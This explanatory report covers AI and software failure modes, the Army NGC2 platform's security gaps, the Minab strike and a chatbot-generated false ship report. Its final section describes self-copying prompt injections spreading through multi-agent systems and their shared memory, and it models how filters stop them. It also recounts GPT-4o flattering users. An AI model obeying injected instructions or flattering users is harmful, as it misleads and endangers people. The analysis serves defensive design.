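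A trial can also miss faults that only a rare input triggers. The 2021 version of NERL's software ran for about two years before it received the flight plan that stopped it. NERL reported that the system had processed over 15 million flight plans since 2018 without encountering that situation, so a waiting period of a few weeks would not have exposed the fault.

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, shows how a fault in an AI model can pass tests. The company released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to roll it back three days later because the model had become too agreeable, even endorsing users' anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI said in May that its standard evaluations and a small user trial had looked positive. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update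 anyway. The rollback worked because the old version was still available and people complained about the new one, but a nurse who receives slightly worse dosing advice may not notice a problem to report.

Version pinning lets a customer, such as a hospital, decide when to change models. Its software keeps using one named version until staff have tested the next. Without pinning, the supplier can replace the model overnight, leaving the hospital with test results for a model it no longer uses. To get the full benefit, the hospital also has to pin the standing instructions, the search library and the filters, since a change in any of them can alter the answers. It also has to keep the previous set in working order, because suppliers eventually withdraw old models.

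Pinning a version creates a security risk because its known weaknesses remain unfixed. CrowdStrike sent content files so quickly because attackers change their methods quickly. A reasonable compromise is to install urgent security fixes in stages lasting hours, and to give changes to a model's medical or operational behaviour a much longer trial.

Pinning can also make a backup less like the primary. If an organisation updates the primary several weeks before the backup, a new fault will usually be in only one of them during that time. This costs far less than writing a second program, but the two versions will still share any older faults. The backup must also be able to read current data, and staff must install urgent security fixes on both.

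## An army command platform without internal access limits

Programs from different companies can still fail together if they use the same data. The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) system connects dozens of such programs to one data layer. In September 2025, an Army official warned in an internal memo that the first prototype did not limit what its users could access. The official described weaknesses but no intrusion, so any account of what an attacker could have done is inference.

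### What NGC2 connects

The Army's older command systems each served one function, such as artillery fire, logistics or airspace management. DVIDS's *Army leaders*, an Army press release from July 2026, explains that NGC2 replaces them with data that all functions share. Before an artillery crew fires, for example, someone has to check that no friendly aircraft will cross the shell's path. If the artillery and airspace programs keep separate records, staff have to transfer the details between them. With shared data, the airspace program can read the planned shot as soon as the artillery program records it.

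*Army Modernization* (2026), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, describes four layers of the Army's command platform. The transport layer carries data over radios and satellite links, and the infrastructure layer provides computers and cloud storage. The data layer is the common source of information for the applications, and the application layer contains the tools soldiers use. Every application depends on the data layer, although it is the cheapest of the four, at $140 million of the $3.3 billion the Army requested for fiscal year 2026.

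A common data layer reduces the number of connections. If 40 applications exchanged data directly, they could need up to 780 links (40 × 39 ÷ 2), and engineers would have to maintain and secure each one. With a data layer, they need only 40. The Army can also replace one application without rebuilding the others, and AI tools can analyse information from all functions together. However, unless the data layer restricts access, each of the 40 connections can give access to everything on the platform.

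In July 2025, the U.S. Army agreed to pay a team led by Anduril, which makes drones and military software, $99.6 million for an 11-month prototype for the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado, according to its *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025). The team included Microsoft and Palantir, the data-analysis company behind the Maven targeting tool. Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time since July* also names Govini, which supplied logistics software, and Strive Works, which integrated AI. Lockheed Martin won a second agreement that summer, for a different data layer at the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii.

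Anduril said its prototype was working in a field test eight weeks after the award. At Fort Carson in September, soldiers used the new software to fire 26 live howitzer missions, so a wrong record could already have had physical consequences.

### What the memo found

Gabriele Chiulli, the Army's authorising official for the prototype, signed the memo on 5 September 2025. Breaking Defense obtained it, and Pomerleau's article there, *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, quoted Chiulli's complaint of "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight". Stone (2025) described the findings in more detail for Reuters in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk,' US Army memo*.

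Any authorised user of the prototype could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or duties. It lacked role-based access, which gives each account only the permissions its holder's job requires. Classified material also needs a clearance check, because people with the same job may have different clearances. Someone who stole a supply clerk's password could presumably have seen artillery plans, airspace restrictions and the positions of friendly units. Role-based access would have limited the thief to supply records.

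Chiulli warned that any user could "access and misuse" classified information, but this does not establish that every user could also change it. Even with read-only access, someone using a stolen account could have told the enemy where the guns were. With write access, they could also have moved a target or removed a friendly unit from the map, and every application that used the record would have shown the change.

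The prototype also had no audit log, a record of which account read or changed each item and when. Such a log lets security staff notice that a supply clerk's account has opened hundreds of artillery plans overnight, though it does not stop the intruder. After blocking the account, staff can use the log to find the records they need to check. Without a log, staff who discovered a single stolen account would have had to distrust the data of every function on the prototype, because the account could reach all of them. Since an intrusion could have gone unrecorded, the lack of a reported one is weak evidence that none took place.

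Chiulli also objected that the platform hosted outside companies' applications whose security the Army had not assessed. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still required assessment. These counts may overstate the danger, since automated scans often flag code that an attacker could not exploit, but the Army had admitted the applications before finding out which flaws mattered.

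The platform lacked a security review for applications before they joined. Isolation would add a second safeguard by limiting each application to the data it needs, much as industrial standards divide equipment into zones. An application often acts with the permissions of the person using it, so an attacker who exploited a flaw in a logistics application could have reached whatever its users could, including artillery, airspace and planning data.

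Together, these weaknesses could let an attacker enter through a flawed application, use the open access to reach the other functions, and go unnoticed because there was no log. Chiulli concluded that an adversary might gain "persistent undetectable access", and that the Army should treat the platform as "very high risk".

### How the Army and the companies replied

Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, described the memo as part of the normal work of finding and fixing flaws. He told Stone that the developers had fixed many of the problems within weeks or days, and that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities. His account is more cautious than the title of Collins (2025), *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*.

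Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot, not the current state of the program". Its founder, Palmer Luckey, later said the company had switched on existing features of its Lattice software that the initial prototype had not included. He accused whoever leaked the memo of acting in bad faith. Palantir replied, "No vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform."

These replies do not contradict Chiulli's findings. Luckey's explanation implies that the prototype did lack the controls, even if the underlying product had them. Palantir's statement covers only its own software, which could be sound even if the system around it let every user see everything. Developers could plausibly fix a known bug or a disabled log quickly. Role-based access takes more work, because someone has to decide what people in each job in a division need to see and change. The replies, as reported in the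 press, included no test results showing how much of this work the developers had finished.

Mike Obadal, the Army's under secretary, objected to the way Chiulli had raised the concerns. "Writing a memo is not how we're going to do business," he said, according to Washington Technology. He thought it would have been easy to get the right people together to talk, and that the Army had gone back to its old habit of documenting grievances. Talking is faster, since developers can start on a flaw the day they hear of it. But a conversation leaves no list of flaws for the next tester to check, and officers who later receive the system cannot find out what risks someone accepted for them. The Army could do both by calling the developers on the first day and keeping a written finding open until a retest shows that the flaw is fixed.

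### One data layer for the whole Army

In June 2026, the Army chose Anduril to lead the baseline for NGC2's common data layer. Breaking Defense's *Army picks Anduril to lead Next Gen C2 common data layer baseline* (2026) reports that Anduril's Lattice and Palantir's Foundry will carry data between the cloud and units in the field. Raft will provide registries of available data and services, and data conversion tools. Lockheed Martin still leads the work at the 25th Infantry Division, but DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline* reports that the company will now help put Anduril's data layer there too.

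A single data layer makes it easier for divisions to exchange information, but a flaw in it could affect every division that uses it, even if they are far apart. In a May 2026 exercise, the U.S. Army used one data platform to link sensors, artillery systems and airspace management while working from Hawaii, the continental United States and the Philippines at the same time.

The Army tentatively plans to equip 11 divisions and four corps with the platform by the end of fiscal year 2032, according to GAO. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told senators in May that he wanted it in all the divisions within two or three years, because he considers moving too slowly the bigger risk. Lawrence (2026) reported in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* that by September the first corps to give up an older network under the Army's consolidated process was receiving the platform.

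According to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, the platform had also grown to more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, for tasks such as planning, drone operations, electronic warfare and tracking units. Joe Welch, who oversees the Army's command-and-control modernisation, said every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it. Security teams keep scanning it afterwards, which matters because vendors update their software continually. Army leaders also told Axios that cybersecurity had shaped the platform from the beginning, a claim that is hard to reconcile with Chiulli's memo.

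During recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether an attacker had compromised it. This is the best public evidence that the Army can now contain a bad application, but Axios does not report what the investigators found or how long the application had been misbehaving. Quarantine stops an application from writing new data, but other functions may already have used what it wrote. Quarantine also removes a tool that soldiers may need in a battle, so an attacker who cannot control an application might still try to get it quarantined by making it look suspicious.

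Commanders had to balance security against ease of use in the field. An earlier version of the tablet software made soldiers repeatedly type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Vendors changed it so that soldiers log in once and the software runs further checks in the background. The change is sensible, but it makes the limits on each account more important, because an enemy who captures a tablet may find it already logged in.

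Soldiers also needed a fallback because some temporarily lost access to parts of the platform when connections were poor, and others were still learning to use the tablets and kept maps on whiteboards instead. A whiteboard that soldiers update from radio reports doesn't depend on the data layer, so it might also help them spot a false record, but one that they copy from the tablet would repeat the error.

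### What the tests covered

The Army Test and Evaluation Command evaluated an exercise held in January and February 2026. According to GAO, the command found progress in all four layers but noted that the exercise had not pushed the transport layer to full capacity. It left a review of the system's vulnerabilities to later tests. In April, The Washington Times (2026) reported that an exercise in May would include electronic warfare and cyberattacks, with Army units fighting one another.

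The prototype's final test was in July at Fort Irwin, California. *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale* (Terrill, 2026) describes a 10-day event with about 10,000 participants and 90 technologies. Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, whose division used the system, called it "functional but not optimized". The Army announced that NGC2 was ready to scale.

Army Cyber Command has assessed the system's defences alongside these tests over the past year and passed its findings to the developers. Neither GAO nor Axios reports what it found. Both commands belong to the Army, while GAO is independent, but its audit covered user needs, schedule and cost, not whether an attacker could break in. Public sources therefore show that the Army has added controls, but not how well they withstand a capable attacker.

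### Why access controls do not stop a false record

Role-based access works only if it covers data as well as applications. Suppose a supply clerk needs four of 40 applications. Blocking the other 36 protects their contents from someone who steals the clerk's account. But if the four can write to records that the 36 read, such as a unit's location, the thief can still feed false data to all 36. The role should therefore let the clerk change fuel and ammunition figures but only read locations.

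AI tools complicate access limits because they are most useful when they can search everything. An assistant with access to all the data might reveal artillery plans to a clerk who could not open them directly. To prevent this, the assistant should retrieve only what the person asking has permission to see.

Even well-designed permissions cannot prevent people from making mistakes in their own jobs. Suppose an observer sees an enemy rocket launcher at easting 4182, on a military grid with steps of 10 metres, and types 4812. The record places the launcher 6.3 kilometres too far east. The artillery application proposes the wrong spot as a target, and the airspace application clears a path to it. The planning application routes a friendly convoy past the launcher's real position because the map shows nothing there. An officer who compares the three screens will find they agree, just as dispatch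 and contingency analysis agreed in the simulated attack on the Texas grid.

| Problem | Role-based access | Logging | Application review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief uses a supply clerk's account | Limits the thief to supply data | Reveals unusual activity and which records to check | No effect |
| A drone application has a serious flaw | Limits the damage if the application has its own narrow permissions | Shows what the application read and changed | May find the flaw before soldiers use it |
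| An observer enters a wrong location | No effect, because entering locations is the observer's job | Shows who entered it and which applications read it | No effect, because the software works correctly |

An attacker who steals the observer's account, or an observer who lies, can create the same false record on purpose. Catching it requires an independent check, such as a drone image or a report from a second observer who has not seen the first report. The data layer could mark a location as unconfirmed until that evidence arrives, and prevent the person who entered the location from confirming it.

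Confirmation takes time, and a launcher may move within minutes. The Army could let unconfirmed reports trigger warnings, since a false warning usually does less harm than a missed one, but require confirmation before the artillery application proposes a target. Commanders would still need authority to override the rule when their own troops are under fire.

Logging becomes more useful once someone has found the mistake. If the log covers reads as well as changes, staff can list every application that used the false location and correct the plans based on it. With a log of changes alone, they can repair the original record but may not know that a convoy is already driving towards the launcher.

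## Military targeting and intelligence: false information accepted as verified

The misplaced rocket launcher in the last example is imaginary, but in two incidents in 2026, neither of them a cyberattack, the US military acted on false information that had passed through its systems in much the same way. On 28 February, at the start of the war with Iran, two American missiles destroyed a school that a database still listed as a military site. That spring, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because a chatbot had misidentified its cargo.

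Most of what is publicly known about both events comes from unnamed officials. The Pentagon began a full investigation of the school strike in March but had not published its report by late September. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military also delayed a related intelligence review. The details below may therefore change.

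### The strike on the school in Minab

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry told Bloomberg what had gone wrong. Bloomberg's account, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), puts the toll at more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives an estimate of 120 children.

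The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper heads US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East and carried out the attack. He testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime and said the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding.

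The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and American databases listed the site as a facility of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. In 2019, an American analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the authoritative database that the military uses to develop targets, so the old classification remained.

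The Decoder reports that staff reviewed the building several times after that without updating the database. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Stale records were a known problem, and in Syria in the mid-2010s some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

The accounts of the imagery are hard to reconcile. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting officials used satellite images that were about seven years old and did not show the school. Images that old would date from around 2019, but earlier commercial images show the pitch and the play markings. The officials' images may have been older than reported, or they may have shown the building but not the signs that it was a school. Newer images would have solved the first problem, but the second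 requires an analyst who knows what to look for.

### Maven and the first day of the war

Central Command planned the opening strikes with the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines more than 150 data inputs. Like the Army's NGC2, it supports several functions, from targeting to command and control. The Minab site was entered into Maven under its old classification, along with other potential targets, and was recommended as a target for the first day.

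The military calls the path from intelligence to weapon launch the "kill chain". After a target passes through Maven, people such as imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders normally review it. The New Indian Express notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says that Anthropic's language model Claude is embedded in Maven and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. None of these accounts establishes whether Claude helped rank the Minab site.

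American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Preparing lists of proposed targets had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts, but officials told Bloomberg that Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. According to The New Indian Express, the military had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days after negotiations with Iran collapsed. If that meant three days of work around the clock, one review team would have had about four minutes per target. Ten teams working in parallel would have had about 43 minutes per target, enough to look at a recent satellite image but not to investigate every doubt.

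Two further checks might have caught the error. One was a review by the Pentagon's specialists in civilian harm, who map the civilians around a target and suggest less dangerous ways to strike it. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these teams by roughly 90%, and Central Command's own team had gone from ten people to one. No specialist reviewed Minab, partly because of the cuts and partly because planners had decided not to involve the group. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised questions about the site.

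The other check, target vetting, tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. American doctrine makes it optional. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it vetted them.

### Maven, stale data or the people who used them?

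Officials in the inquiry partly blame overreliance on Maven. They said some Central Command staff had expected the software to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, although it was not clear why. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data. They added that it is not unusual for users of such tools to come to expect more than the contract promises.

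Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led Project Maven, an earlier Pentagon AI programme, held the command responsible and said there was no excuse for failing to verify the intelligence. He also said the targeting profession had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

These explanations are compatible. The record had been wrong for years before Maven became central to American operations, and removing Maven would not have corrected it. People also make fatal misidentifications when they work more slowly, as in August 2021, when an American drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians. Maven's main contribution was probably speed, which let staff propose far more targets than they could investigate. If some of them also believed that the software checked for outdated records, they had less reason to check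 for themselves.

Palantir's statement fairly describes who owns the data, but it doesn't address how a targeting platform should present old evidence. A program that combines 150 inputs is in a good position to show a commander that the latest image of a site is seven years old. The platform's users may have needed such a warning whether or not the contract required it.

### A missing connection kept the correction out

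In Minab, a gap between two systems stopped a correction. The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative target database. Keeping systems apart can stop errors from spreading, but it isn't always safer because it also blocks accurate information.

The military could build a link that lets analysts send warnings to the target database without letting them edit it. An analyst's note would appear beside the site's classification, and the platform would put the target on hold until someone resolved the disagreement. The note would also remain a separate piece of evidence, which it would not if software merged the two records.

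An enemy able to add notes could exploit such a link by labeling real headquarters as schools, or by adding so many warnings that staff began to ignore them. A warning should therefore trigger a human review instead of automatically removing the target, and staff should be able to see who wrote it. These safeguards take time, but the 2019 note was available for more than six years before the strike.

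### The false report about a Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN published Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The fullest retelling, from Ynet, attributes the story to four people familiar with the incident. Many other outlets have repeated the story, but they rely on CNN and so add little evidence.

An analyst at US Special Operations Command was studying information from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The analyst entered the information into a chatbot, which produced the false conclusion that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN could not establish what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

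The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Officers treated it like any other report and prepared to intercept the ship. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports, citing two of the four sources, that armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air.

Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely and discovered that the chatbot had helped to produce it and had misidentified the cargo. They called off the boarding. One source described the report as "entirely false" and said it had almost started a war. That is one person's judgement, but an armed boarding of a Chinese ship could have caused a serious confrontation.

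The retellings differ on how the chatbot got its material. Ynet reports that the system combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals) held in government databases. According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst supplied both kinds of material. An analyst who chose the documents could have listed them in the report, but if the system searched the databases itself, staff would need its retrieval log to find out which documents it had used.

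Officials also told CNN that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different AI tools under inconsistent instructions, and have no common rules for verifying AI output before acting on it. An officer who receives a report therefore cannot assume that its author checked what a chatbot wrote. One source said similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. In January, Hegseth had announced a strategy to make AI tools available to about three million military and civilian staff.

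### How confidence rises without new evidence

The ship report began with a new error by a chatbot, while the Minab record was an old human classification that nobody had corrected. In both cases, people at each stage treated the previous stage's output as checked, so the information seemed more reliable the further it went. The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the military classification of the Minab site remained high through successive reviews. The second use of AI in the ship case added no evidence about the cargo, but it made the chatbot's guess look like a document that officers were used to trusting.

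An example with invented numbers shows how much the value of an approval depends on the reviewer having separate evidence. Suppose a list has 1,000 sites and 90% of them are classified correctly. A reviewer with separate evidence, such as a new satellite image, approves 95% of the correct classifications and 20% of the wrong ones. That makes 855 correct approvals and 20 wrong ones, so about 98% of the approved classifications are correct. A reviewer who only reads the existing record approves every classification, right or wrong, so the share that is correct stays at 90%.

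| Approvals | Chance the record is right, with separate evidence each time | Chance the record is right, with the same record each time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| One | 97.7% | 90% |
| Two | 99.5% | 90% |
| Three | 99.9% | 90% |

A commander who sees three approvals may assume that the reviewers used separate evidence (first column) when they all relied on the same record (second column). With separate evidence, about 772 of the 1,000 sites pass all three reviews, and only about one of those is wrong. When the reviewers all rely on the record, all 1,000 pass and 100 are wrong. Real reviews presumably fall somewhere in between, because a lawyer or an imagery specialist sometimes notices something that isn't in the record.

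Commanders may resist thorough checks because these also reject real targets. In the same calculation, three reviews with separate evidence reject about 128 sites that really are military, because each reviewer wrongly rejects one in twenty such sites. A commander who wants to disable an enemy's forces on the first day will see those as lost opportunities. The military could recover many of them by sending disputed sites for a closer look instead of dropping them.

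### How often do people accept wrong AI output?

The two incidents do not show how often staff catch errors, because they became known only after something had gone wrong. The officials who described them gave no figures for how many errors staff had caught or missed. Veteran intelligence officials gave CNN their informed opinion that AI tools increase the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly, and that younger analysts who are used to the tools may trust them too readily.

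People also relied too much on computers before AI, as when the FirstEnergy operator trusted his faulty alarm system in 2003. To find out how much AI adds to the problem, an organisation needs to compare people who see the software's advice with people who do not.

A military command could test the platform's effect in training by mixing 100 false records with several hundred correct ones and randomly assigning teams to review them with or without its recommendations. Suppose the teams with recommendations approved 40 of the false records and the teams without them approved 25. The recommendations would then account for about 15 of the 40 mistakes, and removing the AI would not solve the problems behind the other 25. The command should also count the correct records each team rejected, since a team could catch every false record by rejecting everything.

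Repeating the exercise with only four minutes per target would be especially useful, because reviewers would face that kind of deadline on the first day of a war. A review that works well with an hour per target may fail at that pace.

### Dates, source links and mandatory vetting

People could have caught both errors from provenance records if they had seen the records in time. For a target, the most useful item is a date, and the platform should show the date of the newest evidence, such as the latest image that an analyst compared with the classification. If the platform showed only when someone last opened or reviewed a record, the Minab entry could have looked recent after each review that left it unchanged. Copying the record or approving it again should not reset the evidence date.

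The platform could also treat evidence about a site as expired after a set period and stop recommending the site until someone had checked it again. The period could be shorter for buildings in towns, where use changes more often, than for a missile silo in a desert. A fixed limit would sometimes block a legitimate target, so a commander might need authority to override it, with the reason recorded.

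Source links would have helped more in the ship case. Each important claim in an intelligence report would link to the item that supports it, and the report would mark which passages a language model had written. An officer who read that the ship carried nuclear components could then have opened the manifest and asked a specialist what the listed material was. Officials traced the claim to the chatbot only after the military had begun preparing to board the ship.

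Links are of little use if nobody follows them, which is an argument for mandatory vetting. The vetting would have to be independent and would require staff. If vetting one site takes two hours, vetting 1,000 takes 2,000 hours, or a 40-hour week for 50 analysts. Central Command would have struggled to do that in the last days before the war, but the Minab building had been in the database for years. Analysts can vet fixed sites in peacetime and then check only for changes before a strike, but they can't prepare this way for mobile launchers.

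Software could reduce the work further by comparing old and new satellite images or checking a site against public maps, then sending any discrepancies to an analyst. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts favour checking sites against services such as Google Maps. Public maps can also be wrong or out of date, so a match would not prove that a site is military, but a "school" label would be a good reason to pause and investigate.

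### Central Command's changes after the strike

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The platform now reassesses the intelligence behind a target, flags inconsistencies and helps analysts judge whether a building's use is military or civilian. The military has added more open-source information about civilian activity and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. A person familiar with Palantir's work told Bloomberg that the new features had already detected some anomalies.

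Open-source information is the most promising of these changes because it gives reviewers evidence from outside the old database. Commercial images had shown the school for years. Using AI to re-read the same intelligence is a weaker check because the software may repeat an error that its sources share. Different models can also make the same mistake, as the comparison of language models showed. The public accounts give no figures for how many stale records the new features miss or how many accurate ones they flag.

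Maven still cannot correct the authoritative database. If it flags a site and a commander drops the target, the next user will still see the wrong classification unless someone has corrected it in the database. This limit improves security because a fault in Maven cannot rewrite the military's reference data. But it also means that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees MIDB and MARS, needs a quick way to receive Maven's warnings and act on them. Otherwise, the problem of the 2019 note will recur in a newer tool.

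The changes could also encourage the overreliance that officials blamed for the strike, because staff who once wrongly expected Maven to find outdated intelligence now have some reason to expect this. They need to know how often it misses outdated intelligence, and they should never treat the absence of a warning as evidence that someone has verified a target.

### What an attacker could do with one record

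Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* argues that military reliance on AI makes the data it uses a more attractive target. Systems that mix classified intelligence with commercial and open sources have more places where false information can enter, and AI makes forged documents and synthetic images easier to produce. The article cites the ship incident as an example of the risk of combining such sources, not as a case of sabotage.

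The following scenario is an inference from the two accidents. An intruder able to edit the authoritative database could reclassify a school as a barracks, and the entry would resemble the one that reviewers accepted in Minab. Every function that read the database would receive the false entry. The intruder could also protect a real headquarters by listing it as a clinic. Either attack would require access to a classified system, and the intruder could not be sure that anyone would act on the false entry, since the Minab record was wrong for years before it led to a strike.

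False cargo information might be easier to plant, because some of the material in the ship case came from open sources. A party that wanted a confrontation between the United States and China could forge a shipping document and put it where an analyst's chatbot would retrieve it. Source links would protect less against this than against a chatbot's own error, because an officer who followed the link would find a document that supported the claim. The officer would need a second source that the forger could not tamper with, such as the loading port's records.

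The military could require two people to approve any change to a target's classification in the database, and it could keep the earlier versions of each record. These measures would make tampering harder, but they would not help when a record is wrong because the site has changed. A recent image from the military's own satellites could reveal both problems, as long as the reviewer receives it directly from the satellite operators rather than from the database under review.

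## AI agents that pass messages: how an error spreads and what stops it

In the ship incident, a person carried the chatbot's false conclusion from one step to the next. On some newer platforms, language models pass their results directly to each other. Each model works as an agent, meaning it can plan several steps and use tools such as a database, email or a program that runs code.

A grid operator's maintenance department might use such a platform. One agent reads bulletins from equipment suppliers, and a second finds the affected equipment in the operator's register. A third proposes repairs, a fourth chooses a time when the grid can do without the equipment, and a fifth drafts the work order. A coordinating agent assigns the tasks. All six share a memory of earlier work, and they may run on the same model.

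A platform could fail even if each of its agents passes its own tests. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: When Safe Agents Fail Together*, reviewed 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems and found that failures often arise where one agent hands information or authority to another. They also warn that a failure in a group of agents may have nothing to do with how the agents interact. Engineers can check this by removing the link between two agents and repeating the test. If the failure stays the same, the weakness lies in a single agent.

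### Errors and instructions that copy themselves

Suppose the first agent misreads a bulletin and reports that a switch can carry 1,800 amperes instead of 1,300. The normal workflow passes the wrong number to later agents, which may repeat it, leave it out or detect that it contradicts the equipment register.

An instruction hidden in the bulletin can spread further. It might tell the agent to do something harmful and to copy the instruction into its own messages. Each agent that obeys can misuse its own tools and passes the instruction on, perhaps to agents that don't normally see suppliers' bulletins. Researchers demonstrated such self-spreading prompts in test systems in 2024, and *CASPIAN* (2026) lists self-replicating attacks among the major challenges for teams of agents.

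Shared memory can preserve both kinds of fault. If an agent saves the wrong rating or the hidden instruction, another agent may retrieve it weeks later, after staff have corrected the original message. RAND lists memory systems that store harmful content among common weak points.

### A model of errors in a chain

Suppose five agents work one after the other, and each makes an error in 2% of cases. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance that the final result contains at least one is:

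1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096, or 9.6%

Now add a check after each step that catches 80% of errors. Each step then lets through an error in 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.4%, of cases, and the overall figure is:

1 − 0.996⁵ ≈ 0.020, or 2%

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) makes similar assumptions about agents that work in parallel and derives that a team of n agents fails at most n times as often as one agent. The five unchecked steps above have 4.8 times the error rate of a single step, close to the limit of five.

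In this model, a single final check that catches 80% of the wrong results would leave about 2% of all results wrong, about the same as five checks along the way. But the model leaves out the reasons for checking earlier. By the time a final check finds the wrong rating, the repair plan, the schedule and the work order may all match it, and an agent may already have cancelled the order for the replacement part.

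The model also oversimplifies errors. Agents that run on the same AI model may make the same mistakes, and so may a checker on that model, as the earlier comparison of models suggests. A later agent may also correct an error without a formal check, and real checks sometimes reject correct work.

### A model of spreading instructions

A self-copying instruction behaves more like an infection. The number of new infections that each infected agent causes is roughly:

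contacts × acceptance rate × share undetected

If each infected agent sends messages to four others, half of the recipients obey and no filter stops the messages, each infected agent infects an average of 4 × 0.5 × 1 = 2 others. The number of newly infected agents doubles each round, so after five rounds 63 agents are infected, counting the first. If a filter catches 60% of the messages, each infected agent infects an average of 4 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8 others. New infections then tend to fall each round, and the outbreak ends after infecting five agents on average, again counting the first.

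An outbreak dies out if each infected agent infects fewer than one other on average. To get below 1 in this example, the filter has to catch more than half of the messages, or the designers can let each agent contact only one other, which gives 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 even without a filter. An outbreak that dies out can still do serious harm if one of the five infected agents can issue work orders.

This model assumes that every agent has the same number of contacts and that there are always new agents to infect. But a coordinator has far more contacts than the other agents, and a platform with six agents soon runs out of new ones to infect. The model also assumes that the filter has an independent chance of catching each message. In fact the copies are identical, so if the filter misses one, it will probably miss them all. A filter that catches 60% of the wordings attackers try may therefore stop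 some outbreaks completely and leave others growing at the full rate of 2. Similarly, if all the agents run on the same language model, a wording that works on one will probably work on the rest.

### Independent agents and a central coordinator

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of agent team. The researchers used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The six sets of tasks covered web research, financial analysis, crafting objects in Minecraft, office work, fixing software and operating a computer through typed commands. The researchers kept the tools, instructions and computing budget the same across 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement.

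In the independent arrangement, the agents worked alone and the system joined their answers without comparing them. In the centralised one, a coordinator divided up the work and checked the results. The decentralised agents debated each other, and the hybrid teams had a coordinator and some direct messages between workers.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Failures relative to one agent | Trace-level error amplification |
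|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 measure trace-level amplification, which Kim and colleagues define as the extra computing work that coordination failures cause, estimated from the logs of each run. They do not mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. A single agent failed 53.4% of the tasks, so no team could have failed even twice as often. Kim and colleagues also define a task-level factor, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. The third column applies that definition to the average completion rates and gives slightly lower figures.

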